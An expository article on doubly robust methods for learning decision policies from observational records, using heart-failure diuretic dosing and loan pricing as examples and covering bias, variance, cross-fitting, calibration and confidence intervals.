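# Learning decision policies when the models of human behaviour and of reward may be wrong: doubly robust methods and their limits

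## Learning a decision rule from records of human decisions

Policy learning, a part of statistics and machine learning, uses records of past decisions to produce a rule for making future ones. The records may come from doctors choosing treatments, lenders setting prices or websites placing advertisements. Each entry contains what the decision-maker knew about a case, what they did and what followed, but not what would have followed from a different action. Analysts fill that gap with a model of how the decision-makers chose or a model of what each action yields, and either may be wrong. Doubly robust methods combine the two, so that the estimate of how well a new rule would do is correct if either model is right.

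Gutman, Sheiba and colleagues (2025) studied a typical case in *From Observational Data to Clinical Recommendations*. Patients with acute heart failure retain fluid, and doctors give them diuretics, drugs that make the body shed water. In some patients the kidneys then begin to fail. Removing more fluid helps the heart but may leave the kidneys short of blood, and there is no clear guideline on what to do. The doctor must decide when a blood test first shows creatinine, a waste product that healthy kidneys clear, more than 0.3 mg per decilitre above its level at admission. The two options are to cut the diuretic dose over the next 48 hours, or to keep or raise it. The researchers defined the outcome as the percentage of the creatinine rise that had reversed by the last reading within a week. Their data covered 2,157 such stays at one large university hospital between 2004 and 2015. For a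 patient whose dose the doctor cut, nobody knows how creatinine would have changed on the old dose.

What the record holds about a patient before the decision is the *context*, written $x$; in this study it ran to about 200 items, among them laboratory results, earlier admissions and other drugs. The dose decision is the *action*, $a$, and the return of creatinine is the *reward*, $r$. A *policy*, $\pi$, is a rule that assigns an action, or a probability for each action, to every case. "Cut the dose for everyone" is a policy, and so is the doctors' existing practice, although nobody ever wrote it down. The *value* of a policy is the average reward that would follow if the policy decided all cases:

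$$V(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\sum_a \pi(a\mid x)\,r(x,a)\Big],$$

where $r(x,a)$ is the true average reward of action $a$ in context $x$. *Regret* is the gap between the value of the best available policy and that of the policy chosen. The word "available" matters, because practical limits often rule out the best policy imaginable. A clinic may want a decision tree short enough to use at the bedside, or, as *Annotation-Assisted Learning of Treatment Policies From Multimodal Electronic Health Records* (2025) notes, it may have the means to treat only a fixed number of patients.

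A policy's value depends on the reward used to score it. Using a reward based on creatinine, Gutman and colleagues estimated the value of cutting the dose for everyone at roughly 40%, compared with 22% for the doctors' own decisions. When they scored the same policy on readmission for heart failure within 30 days, it did worse than current care.

A model is *misspecified* if its assumed form cannot match the truth, however much data it is given. Suppose that both too much and too little fluid in the body harm the kidneys. A reward model that allows only a straight-line relation between fluid and recovery will then be wrong even with records from a million patients, whereas ordinary sampling error shrinks as records accumulate.

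### Two estimators with one model each

Suppose the hospital wants to know the value of cutting the dose for everyone. The *direct method* starts from a *reward model*, $\hat r(x,a)$, which is an estimate of the average reward of each action in each kind of case. It averages the model's predictions for the actions that the new policy would take in the $n$ recorded cases:

$$\hat V_{\text{DM}}(\pi)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_a \pi(a\mid x_i)\,\hat r(x_i,a).$$

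*Inverse propensity weighting* does without a reward model. It uses a *behaviour model*, $\hat\mu(a\mid x)$, which is an estimate of the probability (the *propensity*) with which past decision-makers took each action in each kind of case. It then averages the rewards that actually occurred, scaling each one up or down according to how much more or less often the new policy would take that action:

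$$\hat V_{\text{IPW}}(\pi)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{\pi(a_i\mid x_i)}{\hat\mu(a_i\mid x_i)}\,r_i.$$

In an invented example, doctors treat 200 patients, half of them mildly ill and half severely ill. They cut the dose for 80 of the mild cases and 20 of the severe ones. After a cut, 60% of mild patients and 30% of severe ones recover, so the true recovery rate if everyone's dose were cut is 45%. The plain recovery rate among the 100 patients who had the cut is 54%, which is too high because the doctors mostly chose mild cases. The direct method predicts 60% for each mild case and 30% for each severe one, and averaging these predictions over all 200 patients gives 45%. Weighting counts each mild patient who had the cut 1/0.8 = 1.25 times and each severe one 1/0.2 = 5 times, which also gives 45%.

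When the reward model is wrong, the bias of the direct method is the model's average error over the cases and the actions the new policy would choose. A reward model that ignores severity predicts 54% for every patient, and the estimate is nine points too high no matter how many patients the hospital adds. Dudík, Langford and Li (2011), in *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning*, note that the analyst fits the reward model without reference to the policy being evaluated, so it may fit well in regions irrelevant to that policy and poorly where accuracy matters. Kang and Schafer (2008), in *Demystifying Double Robustness*, warn about extrapolation. If the patients who received an action differ greatly from those who did not, predictions for the second group depend more on the model's assumed shape than on any data.

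The bias of weighting is the relative error in the propensities, multiplied by the true reward and averaged over cases. Because weighting divides by the estimated propensity, a small error biases the estimate most where the action was rare. If the behaviour model put the chance of a cut for severe patients at 10% when it was really 20%, each severe patient who received a cut would count ten times instead of five, and the estimate would rise from 45% to 60%. The same ten-point error for mild patients, 70% instead of 80%, would raise it only to about 49%.

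Weighting is also noisy, even when the propensities are exactly right. In the example, the outcomes of 20 severely ill patients represent those of 100, so two or three unlucky outcomes among the 20 would visibly shift the result. The direct method is largely free of this noise. Dudík and colleagues show that its variance has no term that depends on the past policy. They write that the direct method usually has large bias, while weighting usually has large variance.

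They also thought the behaviour model was usually easier to get right than the reward model. That holds for the settings they had in mind, web search and advertising, where the past decision-maker is largely a program and the company can log the probability of every choice. People such as doctors and loan officers don't log probabilities, so their behaviour model must be estimated from the records, just as the reward model is. This mostly removes the usual reason for trusting one model more than the other, which is a good part of the appeal of a method that uses both.

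Survey statisticians were the first to develop the estimator behind doubly robust methods. In 1952 Horvitz and Thompson weighted survey answers by the inverse of each person's chance of selection, which the survey's designer had fixed in advance. In 1976 Cassel, Särndal and Wretman proposed predicting everybody's answer with a regression, then correcting the total with the weighted prediction errors of those who did answer. *Generalized Regression Estimation and Pareto πps*, a Statistics Sweden report (Rosén, 2000), traces the generalised regression estimator of official statistics to their paper. In 1994 Robins, Rotnitzky and Zhao independently developed a more general version for regression with missing data. In that setting nobody fixes the chance that an answer goes missing, so the analyst has to model it too, and this second model may also be wrong. The method extends easily to decisions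 because the reward of the action not taken is a missing answer. Dudík, Langford and Li introduced the estimator to policy learning in 2011. A longer account, *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Optimization* (Dudík, Erhan and colleagues, 2015), acknowledges that Murphy, van der Laan and Robins had published an estimator for medical treatment rules in 2001 that reduces to the same formula.

### What both estimators assume about the records

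The direct method and weighting, and any combination of them, need three things to be true of the records themselves.

*Ignorability* is the assumption that, among cases with the same recorded context, the action taken was unrelated to the rewards that the various actions would have brought. A common violation occurs when a doctor keeps the diuretic high because a patient looks grey and breathless, but doesn't record those signs in the chart. The patient's poor state then affects both the dose and the outcome, which is called *unobserved confounding*. Gutman and colleagues stress that no test on the data can establish ignorability, and that the bias from unobserved confounding does not fade as the sample grows. Instead, they spent months in discussion with the clinicians, visited the ward, and checked that every factor the doctors mentioned was in the hospital's electronic record. This is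 about as much as anyone can do, though doctors can only name the factors they are aware of.

Langevin (2026), in *Policy Learning with Observational Data*, is more sceptical of the assumption. He studies hepatitis C treatments among Canadian patients who also have HIV, and says the assumption is often unrealistic because datasets seldom record factors such as frailty and social support. He adds that it does not help in choosing which recorded variables to adjust for. He replaces it with a weaker condition, that treatment is unrelated to patients' prospects within each of a small number of hidden health states. This allows for unrecorded factors that are constant within a state, but the states must be recovered from the data.

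*Overlap* is the condition that every action the new policy may take was sometimes taken in similar past cases. Formally, the true propensity $\mu(a\mid x)$ must be above zero wherever $\pi(a\mid x)>0$. A clear guideline can violate this condition, because if every patient above some threshold gets the drug, the records contain no untreated patients above it. *Offline Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Pricing of Consumer Credit* (2022) uses car-loan records from an online lender in the United States. These records cover only approved applications, so they provide no evidence about a policy that would also lend to applicants the lender rejected.

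Unlike ignorability, overlap can be partly checked from the data. A behaviour model that perfectly separates the treated from the untreated suggests that similar patients always got the same treatment, which leaves nothing to compare, although such accuracy would be welcome in most of machine learning. Gutman and colleagues kept only patients whose estimated chance of having the dose kept or raised lay between 0.21 and 0.9, which was 461 of the 530 stays in their test set. For the others, their system leaves the choice to the doctor. They argue that little is lost, since doctors who nearly always treat a kind of patient in one way seldom want advice about it.

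*Consistency* is the assumption that the recorded reward is the one the action would produce as the policy would carry it out. The diuretics study acknowledges that it breaks this assumption, because it treats "keep the dose" and "raise the dose" as one action. Its justification is that both express the same intention, to put the heart first. Still, a recommendation to "keep or raise" has no single outcome, and the study's reward models predicted creatinine less accurately in that group. Prescriptions raise a similar problem. A record may show twelve weeks of tablets when the patient took them for five, so Langevin measures treatment by the share of the prescribed period that the patient actually covered. In its broad form, the assumption also excludes spillovers between cases, as when treating one patient for an infection protects the next, or when one patient takes the last available bed.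 Gutman and colleagues list these demands separately, as a fourth condition.

Missing information is a different problem from misspecification. An analyst can correctly model how doctors respond to everything in the chart and still get the wrong value for a policy if the doctors were also responding to something the chart doesn't record.

### Three things called a human model

Researchers who say that a method tolerates "a wrong model of human behaviour" may mean any one of three models, and evidence that the method tolerates errors in one is little reason to think it tolerates errors in the others.

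The behaviour model describes how people chose in the past. For the diuretics data, it estimates what share of patients with given test results and history had their dose cut. It does not have to capture the doctors' reasons. Gutman and colleagues fitted their model with an off-the-shelf machine-learning method, checked that the predicted shares matched the observed ones, and asked clinicians whether the most influential variables made medical sense.

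A *response model* is an estimate of how people will act once a new policy, recommendation or rule is in force. The definition of value assumes that the policy decides every case, but most systems of this kind only advise. Langevin gives the example of warfarin, a blood thinner that guidelines recommend for many patients with an irregular heartbeat and a high risk of stroke. Many of these patients do not get it because of undue emphasis on the danger of bleeding. Patients also depart from recommendations when they stop a treatment early, and Langevin builds imperfect adherence into the policy itself. Gutman and colleagues note at the end of their paper that the presence of a recommender may also change care well beyond the single decision it addresses. Records from 2004 to 2015 describe doctors who had no such system, so even a perfect model of those doctors could poorly predict how later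 doctors will act with one.

A *choice model* is an assumption about how a person's choices or comparisons arise from what the person values. The diuretics study did not need one, because the researchers and clinicians chose the reward and the laboratory measured it. An analyst needs a choice model when nobody has recorded a reward and it must be inferred from people's choices. Suppose a doctor keeps the dose high in four out of five severe cases. She may care more about the heart than about the kidneys, expect the kidneys to recover anyway, or be continuing what the previous shift ordered. All three explanations fit the same behaviour model, with a propensity of 80%, but they imply different things about what she is trying to achieve. The same problem arises when people compare two answers from a language model, because the analyst observes only their preferences and has to infer the reward.

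The reward can also depend on other people's behaviour. *STEEL* (2023) learns a pricing policy from 208,085 car-loan records from July 2002 to November 2004, each with the applicant's credit score and loan terms, the monthly payment the lender offered and whether the applicant accepted. Here the behaviour model describes how the lender set prices. The applicant's decision is also human behaviour, but it belongs in the reward model because the lender earns nothing from a declined offer. Any rate cuts by rival lenders in response to the new prices belong in a response model.

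Of these three models, the classical doubly robust guarantee concerns only the behaviour model. *A review and evaluation of doubly robust approaches* covers four doubly robust estimators, each of which protects against an error in either the "outcome" model or the "treatment" model. In policy learning, these are the reward model and the behaviour model. A hospital with a sound reward model is therefore protected against errors about how its doctors used to prescribe, but not against errors about whether they will follow the new advice or what their prescriptions reveal about their aims.

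## What the theory guarantees when one model is wrong

The doubly robust estimator takes the reward model's predictions and corrects them with the errors that the model made on the recorded cases:

$$\hat V_{\text{DR}}(\pi)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[\sum_a \pi(a\mid x_i)\,\hat r(x_i,a)+\frac{\pi(a_i\mid x_i)}{\hat\mu(a_i\mid x_i)}\big(r_i-\hat r(x_i,a_i)\big)\Big].$$

The first term in the brackets is the direct method. The difference $r_i-\hat r(x_i,a_i)$ is the *residual*, the amount by which the actual reward exceeded the prediction for the action the decision-maker took. The fraction in front of it is the weight from inverse propensity weighting, applied to the residual instead of the whole reward. If the new policy would never take the recorded action, the weight is zero and the prediction is not corrected.

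In the invented hospital, doctors cut the dose for 80 of 100 mild patients and 20 of 100 severe ones. The reward model that ignores severity predicts 54% for everybody, when the true figures are 60% for mild patients and 30% for severe ones. Its residuals therefore average +6 points among the mild patients who had the cut and −24 points among the severe ones. After weighting, the 80 represent all 100 mild patients and the 20 represent all 100 severe ones, so the average correction is −9 points and the estimate is the true 45%. Now suppose the reward model is right, but the behaviour model gives severe patients a 10% chance of a cut instead of 20%. Their weights are then twice what they should be, but their residuals average zero, so the estimate is still 45%.

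### The bias is a product of two errors

Take one kind of case, in which the new policy always chooses a certain action. Let $\Delta=\hat r-r$ be the modelled minus the true reward of that action, and let $\delta=1-\mu/\hat\mu$ be one minus the ratio of the true to the estimated propensity. The action turns up in the records with probability $\mu$. Each time it does, it brings a residual that averages $r-\hat r$ and carries a weight of $1/\hat\mu$. The expected estimate is therefore

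$$\hat r+\frac{\mu}{\hat\mu}\,(r-\hat r)=r+\Delta-(1-\delta)\Delta=r+\Delta\delta.$$

Averaging over all kinds of case gives Dudík and colleagues' theorem that the bias of the doubly robust estimate is the mean of $\Delta\delta$. The same steps give the biases of the methods that use only one model.

| Estimator | Expected estimate in one kind of case | Bias |
|---|---|---|
| Direct method | $\hat r$ | $\Delta$ |
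| Inverse propensity weighting | $(\mu/\hat\mu)\,r$ | $-r\delta$ |
| Doubly robust | $\hat r+(\mu/\hat\mu)(r-\hat r)$ | $\Delta\delta$ |

Dudík and colleagues point out in their longer account that both single-model methods are special cases of the doubly robust one. The doubly robust method reduces to pure weighting when the reward model predicts zero for everything, and to the direct method when $\hat\mu$ is infinitely large, which makes the correction zero.

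The bias is zero if either model is right everywhere, because one factor in the product is then zero. The estimate is also unbiased if the reward model is right only for mild patients and the behaviour model is right only for severe ones, because the product is zero in each group. When both models are slightly wrong, the product is smaller than either error alone. For example, a reward error of 0.1 and a relative propensity error of 0.2 give a bias of 0.02.

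Most earlier analyses assumed that the number of records goes to infinity or that a model had the right form. Dudík and colleagues needed neither assumption, and their longer account bounds the error for any number of records. With high probability, the error is at most the product of the two models' error bounds plus a sampling term. Only the sampling term shrinks as records accumulate, so if both models stay wrong, the estimate can be precise but inaccurate even with a very large data set.

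### When two wrong models are better than one

Suppose that treating a certain kind of patient yields a true average reward of 0.6, and the reward model predicts 0.5. Doctors treated such patients with probability 0.2, and the behaviour model estimates 0.25. The direct method gives 0.50. Weighting gives $0.6\times 0.2/0.25=0.48$. The doubly robust estimate is $0.5+0.8\times 0.1=0.58$, because the weighted residuals add back four fifths of the reward model's 0.1 shortfall.

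If the alternative is known to yield 0.55, treating is the right choice. An analyst using the direct method or weighting would reject treatment, but one using the doubly robust estimate would choose it, even though both of its models are wrong.

Now suppose the behaviour model estimates the propensity as 0.05. Treated patients appear in the records as often as before, but each of their residuals gets four times the correct weight. The doubly robust estimate becomes $0.5+4\times 0.1=0.90$. If the alternative is worth 0.70, the analyst would now treat these patients and lose 0.1 per case. The direct method's estimate is still 0.50, which leads to the right choice.

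| True value of treating: 0.60 | Estimated propensity 0.25 | Estimated propensity 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Direct method | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Inverse propensity weighting | 0.48 | 2.40 |
| Doubly robust | 0.58 | 0.90 |

The formulas show where the correction stops helping. The direct method is off by $\Delta$ and the doubly robust estimate by $\Delta\delta$, so the correction reduces the bias only if $|\delta|<1$. Since $\delta=1-\mu/\hat\mu$, this means that $\mu/\hat\mu$ must be below 2, or

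$$\hat\mu>\tfrac12\,\mu.$$

In a given kind of case, the correction helps only if the estimated propensity is more than half the true one, whatever the size of the reward model's error. With a true propensity of 0.2, the limit is 0.1. At 0.1 the estimate is 0.70, as far above the truth as the direct method is below it. A similar calculation shows that the doubly robust estimate has a smaller bias than weighting if $|\Delta|<r$, which for positive rewards means that the predicted reward is between zero and twice the true value.

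Overestimating a propensity is much safer than underestimating it. An estimate that is too high gives a $\delta$ between 0 and 1, so the correction is too small but in the right direction. Dudík and colleagues note in the longer account that an analyst may benefit from deliberately inflating the propensities or setting a floor under them, which adds some bias but reduces noise. As with weighting alone, the danger is greatest for rare actions, where an estimate of 1% instead of 4% is wrong by a factor of four.

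The rule holds within one kind of case but can fail for an average over several. In the hospital example, suppose the reward model ignores severity and the behaviour model uses a probability of 10% instead of 20% for severe patients. The correction removes the error for mild patients, but it overshoots for severe patients and turns an error of +24 points into one of −24. The direct method's errors of −6 and +24 points partly cancelled, so its estimate was 54%, nine points too high. The doubly robust estimate is 33%, twelve points too low. Simulations are needed to study how often two wrong models produce this result in practice.

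### What the correction does to the noise

For a policy that picks one action in each kind of case, the variance of the estimate is, according to Dudík and colleagues,

$$\frac1n\Big(\mathbb E[\varepsilon^2]+\operatorname{Var}_x[\,r+\Delta\delta\,]+\mathbb E_x\Big[\frac{1-\mu}{\mu}\,\Delta^2(1-\delta)^2\Big]\Big).$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the random part of a recorded reward, multiplied by its weight. Two patients of the same kind can receive the same treatment and have different outcomes, and weighting magnifies that difference. The middle term comes from which cases happened to be in the sample. The last term arises because the action is seen only in some cases, and it grows as the action becomes rarer. The formula for weighting alone is the same, except that the last term has the whole reward $r$ in place of the error $\Delta$. So the reward model reduces the noise as long as its predictions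 are closer to $r$ than zero is.

In the hospital example, the gain is modest. With the right propensities and the reward model that ignores severity, the last term is 0.116, compared with 0.225 for weighting, but the first term is 0.675 for both. The standard error for 200 patients falls from 6.8 points to 6.4. A perfect reward model would reduce it only to 5.9, because most of the noise comes from whether individual patients recover, and no reward model can remove that.

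The corresponding formula gives the direct method a standard error of only about 1.1 points when the reward model is correct, but it treats that model as fixed. If the analyst estimates the two recovery rates from the same 200 patients, the actual standard error is about 5.8 points, because the rate for severe patients is estimated from 20 outcomes. Much of the direct method's apparent precision therefore comes from ignoring the error in fitting the model.

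The factor $(1-\delta)^2$ equals $(\mu/\hat\mu)^2$, so estimating a propensity at a quarter of its true value multiplies the last term by 16. Underestimation therefore adds noise as well as bias.

### From estimating a value to choosing a policy

To learn a policy, the analyst estimates the value of every policy in a permitted class, such as all decision trees with two levels, and picks the one with the highest estimate. Errors matter only if they change which policy ranks highest. If every estimate is 0.1 too high, the analyst still picks the best policy. Similarly, an error of 0.1 in the estimated value of one action does no harm when the alternative is 0.3 worse.

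A search over many policies favours those whose values the estimator overestimates. The largest error over the whole policy class therefore has to be small, which is a stronger requirement than accuracy for any single policy chosen beforehand. If no estimate is off by more than $B$, the regret is at most $2B$, because at worst the estimator underestimates the best policy's value by $B$ and overestimates the chosen policy's value by $B$.

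Athey and Wager (2017), in *Efficient Policy Learning*, turned this into a general guarantee for doubly robust learning. For a choice between action 1 and action 0, each recorded case receives a score

$$\hat\Gamma_i=\hat r(x_i,1)-\hat r(x_i,0)+\frac{a_i-\hat e(x_i)}{\hat e(x_i)\,(1-\hat e(x_i))}\,\big(r_i-\hat r(x_i,a_i)\big),$$

where $\hat e(x)$ is the estimated propensity of action 1. The score estimates how much more action 1 would bring than action 0. A policy gains the score of each case in which it chooses action 1 and loses the score of each case in which it chooses action 0, and the learned policy is the one with the highest total. A single score means little. In the example with predictions of 0.5 and 0.55 and an estimated propensity of 0.25, a treated patient who recovers scores 1.95 and one who does not scores −2.05. Only averages over many similar patients say anything about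 whom to treat.

The search for the best policy is equivalent to a classification problem in which the sign of each score is the label and its size is the weight. Solving this problem exactly can still be hard, and Athey and Wager caution that their theorem does not cover faster approximate methods.

Under their conditions, expected regret is at most

$$C\sqrt{\frac{d\,S^*}{n}},$$

leaving out a factor that equals one unless the signal in the data is exceptionally strong. $S^*$ is the variance of the scores under the best policy in the class. The *Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension*, $d$, measures how flexible the class is. It is the largest number of cases that policies in the class can divide between the two actions in every possible way. Four times as many records halve the bound. Each further level of a decision tree roughly doubles its complexity, which raises the bound by a factor of about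 1.4. A budget limit only shrinks the class, so it does no damage to the guarantee.

The constant $C$ has no stated value, and the bound applies only above some unspecified number of records. A hospital can therefore use the bound to judge how fast regret should fall as data accumulate, but not how large the regret is with 2,000 patients.

The theorem also requires overlap, meaning that propensities are bounded away from zero and one. The records must identify the effects of the actions, either through ignorability or through an *instrument*, something that shifted the decisions but affects the reward in no other way. These are substantial conditions, and neither the reward model nor the behaviour model can ensure that they hold. *Producing Policy Recommendations* (2026), a review of this field, describes the identification condition as the key departure from earlier theory, which required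 a known random assignment.

Finally, Athey and Wager's bound requires both models to converge to the truth, so it does not cover a misspecified reward model. In that case, the bias $\Delta\delta$ still goes to zero if the behaviour model converges to the truth. For a policy class of limited flexibility, the regret also goes to zero, but possibly only as fast as the behaviour model improves.

### Why two slow models can suffice

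In return, the theorem allows the models to learn slowly. Sampling noise in an average shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$. Flexible machine-learning models usually improve more slowly, because they have to learn a whole function rather than one number. Suppose the typical error of each model shrinks like $n^{-1/4}$. With 10,000 records that error is about 0.1, ten times the order of the sampling noise, and the direct method may carry all of it into the value estimate. In the doubly robust estimate, the two models' errors are multiplied together, and their product shrinks like $n^{-1/2}$, which is 0.01 here.

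Athey and Wager require the mean squared errors of the reward model and the weights to fall slightly faster than $n^{-\zeta_r}$ and $n^{-\zeta_\mu}$ respectively, where $\zeta_r + \zeta_\mu \geq 1$. A good behaviour model can therefore make up for a poor reward model, and vice versa, as long as both improve as $n$ grows.

Acting directly on the reward model also has a guarantee, but a weaker one. Brandfonbrener, Whitney and colleagues (2021) prove in *Offline Contextual Bandits with Overparameterized Models* that taking the action with the highest predicted reward has regret of at most $2/\sqrt\tau$ times the reward model's root mean squared error, where $\tau$ is a lower limit on the propensities. With an error of 0.1 and a limit of 0.2, the bound is about 0.45. The actual regret may be far smaller, but the bound shrinks only as fast as the reward model's error, with no second factor to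 reduce it further.

Convergence at $n^{-1/4}$ is a strong requirement when the context includes many variables. *Doubly robust inference via calibration* (van der Laan, Luedtke and Carone, 2024) gives the usual rate for a function of $d$ variables with $s$ derivatives as $n^{-s/(2s+d)}$. This rate reaches $n^{-1/4}$ only if $s$ is at least $d/2$. The diuretics records contain about 200 items per patient, so in this worst-case calculation the reward function would need about 100 derivatives. Real functions may be far simpler, for instance because only a few items matter, but that is an assumption about the hospital, which the theorem cannot establish.

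Chen, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Doubly Robust Off-Policy Learning on Low-Dimensional Manifolds by Deep Neural Networks*, make an assumption of this kind, that the recorded contexts lie on a smooth surface whose dimension is much lower than the number of values in each context. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels in three colours consists of 150,528 numbers, and under existing theory, learning from such pictures would require an impractically large number of examples. Yet many pictures of one object differ only in position, rotation and angle of view. Chen and colleagues use neural networks for the reward model, the behaviour model and the policy. They prove finite-sample regret bounds that depend on the dimension of the surface, and their results also cover actions on a continuous scale, such as a dose.

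### Cross-fitting

The derivation of the bias assumed that both models were fixed before the analyst looked at the records they were applied to. If the analyst fits both models to those same records, the residuals are too small, because the reward model has already been fitted to the chance variation in those patients' outcomes.

Cross-fitting avoids this without permanently setting aside part of the data. The analyst divides the records into, say, five parts, fits both models on four of them and computes scores for the fifth, then rotates until every record has a score from models fitted without it. Athey and Wager then use all the scores to search for the best policy. Their theorem allows any machine-learning method that predicts accurately enough on new cases.

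Brandfonbrener and colleagues show that the correction disappears in the extreme case where the reward model reproduces its training data exactly, as modern neural networks often can. Such a model predicts 1 for every patient who recovered after the treatment given and 0 for every patient who did not, so every residual is zero. The doubly robust estimate is then identical to the direct method's, however good the behaviour model is. The analyst can't see this from the output and may believe that two models protect the estimate when only one does.

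Cross-fitting restores the residuals but leaves another problem when the policy is also very flexible. Brandfonbrener and colleagues construct a case with two actions. Action 1 always yields 0. Action 2 yields 1 or −2 with equal chance, so it is worse on average, at −0.5. Past decision-makers picked each action half the time, and the analyst knows both the true average rewards and the true propensities. Suppose that in one recorded case action 2 would have yielded 1. Action 1 scores higher if the decision-maker took it. If they took action 2 instead, the weighted residual is $2\times1.5=3$, and action 2 scores higher by 2.5. A policy that can choose separately for every recorded case will therefore copy the past decision in cases like this, so its choices depend on chance.

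A simple policy cannot fit the noise in individual outcomes, because it has to treat similar cases alike and the good and bad draws average out. Athey and Wager therefore limit the flexibility of the policy class. The reward and behaviour models can still be as complex as the analyst likes, provided that cross-fitting is used, so that each case is scored by models fitted to other cases. Brandfonbrener and colleagues go further and doubt that there is any reason to use a doubly robust method when the propensities are known and the reward model is flexible enough to contain the truth. Their doubt is reasonable under those conditions, but the propensities are rarely known in records of doctors' decisions.

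### A good estimate with a bad confidence interval

A value estimate is *consistent* if it gets arbitrarily close to the true value as the number of records grows. The doubly robust estimate is consistent if at least one of the two models, of behaviour or of reward, converges to the truth. A 95% confidence interval should contain the true value in 95% of repeated samples, and the standard interval around the doubly robust estimate generally does so only if both models converge to the truth.

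The interval can miss the truth because its width shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$, while the bias may shrink more slowly. Suppose the reward model's error stays at 0.1, the behaviour model's relative error falls like $n^{-1/4}$, and the errors do not cancel, so the bias is their product. With 10,000 records, the bias is 0.01. If the scores have a standard deviation of 0.5, the standard error is 0.005, half the bias, and the interval contains the truth slightly less than half the time. With a million records, the bias falls to 0.003 but the standard error falls to 0.0005, so the interval almost never contains the truth, even though the estimate is more accurate.

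This matters to a hospital when its decision depends on the interval, for example if managers will adopt a policy only when its advantage over current care is statistically clear. In that case, more data can make managers more confident in a wrong conclusion.

Van der Laan and colleagues review several proposed repairs. The oldest is to use simple parametric models, such as an ordinary logistic regression for the propensity. If one of the two models has the right form, suitable intervals remain valid even if the other is wrong. But in practice both simple models may well be wrong, which was the original difficulty. Other methods work with many variables and require one of the two models to depend on only a few of them. These methods rely on specially designed regressions, so an analyst cannot just use a preferred machine-learning method.

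Mark van der Laan started a more general approach in 2014, which Benkeser and colleagues extended in 2017. It can use any learning method, and it adjusts the two fitted models repeatedly until the harmful part of the bias is gone. The procedure is hard to analyse and slow on large data sets, and statisticians must derive a new version for each new quantity of interest. Its guarantees also mainly cover a model that stays wrong however much data it is given, and offer little help with one that approaches the truth too slowly.

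Van der Laan and colleagues replace the repeated adjustments with one round of *calibration*. A reward model is calibrated if, among cases with a prediction of 0.5, the recorded rewards average 0.5. The analyst first obtains cross-fitted predictions, then fits a non-decreasing step function that maps each prediction to the average reward observed among cases with similar predictions. This is *isotonic regression*, a standard method with no tuning parameters. The analyst calibrates the inverse propensities in the same way and puts both results into the usual doubly robust formula.

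In the hospital example, the behaviour model gave severe patients a 10% chance of a dose cut, but 20 out of 100 had one. Calibration corrects the estimate to 20%, which changes the weight from 10 to 5 and moves the doubly robust estimate from 33% to 45%, even though the reward model still ignores severity. But calibration cannot separate patients whom a model has lumped together. The reward model predicts 54% for everyone, and 54% of those who had the cut recovered, so it is already calibrated and does not change.

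More generally, after calibration the residuals are unrelated to any function of the model's own predictions. This corrects for the part of the behaviour model's error that is predictable from the reward model's output. Calibrating the inverse propensities likewise corrects for the part of the reward model's error that is predictable from the behaviour model's output. Van der Laan and colleagues have to assume that the remaining parts of the two errors are not too strongly correlated. They argue that this assumption is plausible if the errors vary smoothly with the true and estimated values.

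Given that assumption, one model must converge faster than $n^{-1/4}$, but the other may converge arbitrarily slowly or stay wrong however much data there is. The analyst does not need to know which model is which. When a model may be permanently wrong, the confidence intervals come from a bootstrap, which repeats the calculation on resampled records. In tests on partly simulated data sets, van der Laan and colleagues found less bias and better coverage than the standard method gave.

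Any such repair needs some extra assumption. Van der Laan and colleagues explain that other researchers have proved the standard doubly robust method is already optimal if one assumes nothing about the two functions beyond how accurately they can be learned. These intervals also assume that the policy was fixed in advance. If an analyst picks the best of many policies, its estimated value tends to be too high on the records used to select it.

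### Propensities known by design

In a randomised trial, or on a website that chooses at random and logs the probability of each choice, the behaviour model is known and doesn't have to be estimated. Then $\delta=0$ in every kind of case, and the doubly robust estimate is unbiased for any number of records and any reward model, provided that the reward model was fitted on other data. A bad reward model can only make the estimate noisier. The difficulty with confidence intervals also disappears, because the product of the two models' errors is zero.

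Dudík and colleagues tested this case on nine public classification data sets with between 214 and 20,000 examples. Each example had one correct label out of 4 to 26. They treated the choice of a label as the action, drew one label at random for each example and revealed only whether it was right, so the propensities were known exactly. The reward model was linear and too simple for the task. Over 500 repetitions, the direct method had a large bias, while weighting and the doubly robust method had none, and the doubly robust estimates were less noisy than those from weighting. The advantage was greater when the researchers trained classifiers on losses filled in by each method, with the doubly robust classifiers performing better on all nine data sets. For this training, they fitted the reward model on the same records, without cross-fitting, and expected this to do little harm. That expectation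 is more plausible for a linear model than for a large neural network.

When the propensities are known, weighting alone also gives good regret bounds. According to Athey and Wager, Kitagawa and Tetenov proved that it reaches the $\sqrt{d/n}$ rate in this setting and gave a bound that holds for finite samples. When the propensities have to be estimated, weighting alone generally learns more slowly, and the doubly robust scores then matter for the theoretical guarantees as well as for reducing noise.

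Randomisation fixes only the probability of being offered an action, so knowing this propensity does not replace a model of how people respond to the offer. In a drug trial, some patients do not take their assigned treatment, for reasons that may relate to their health. Athey and Wager note that an analyst can avoid this problem by evaluating the offer instead of the drug, if patients will comply with the eventual policy as they did in the trial. They doubt that patients always will, since people may follow their own doctor's prescription more faithfully than a random assignment.

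### Sequences of decisions

Each case so far has involved one decision. Doctors often choose a dose every day, and today's dose affects the patient's condition tomorrow. Dudík and colleagues identify this dependence as the main difference between their setting and research on treatment over time.

The doubly robust argument extends by working backwards from the last decision. Let $\hat q(x_t,a)$ predict the total reward from step $t$ onwards if the doctor takes action $a$ now and the new policy decides everything afterwards, and let $\hat q(x_t,\pi)$ be its average over the actions that the policy would take now. The estimate at step $t$ is then

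$$\hat V_t=\hat q(x_t,\pi)+\frac{\pi(a_t\mid x_t)}{\hat\mu(a_t\mid x_t)}\big(r_t+\hat V_{t+1}-\hat q(x_t,a_t)\big).$$

This is the earlier formula with the estimated value of the future added to the current reward. The bias at each step is again a product of two errors, so only one of the two models has to be right at each step, and it can be a different one each time. But the reward model is now harder to get right, because it must also predict the consequences of all later decisions.

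Because $\hat V_{t+1}$ is inside the bracket, the weight at step $t$ multiplies the weight at step $t+1$, and so on to the end. Few records match a new policy over a long stretch, so the product can become large for those that do. If doctors chose the policy's action half the time on each of ten days, independently each day, only one patient in 1,024 received the policy's whole course, and that patient's last residual gets a weight of 1,024.

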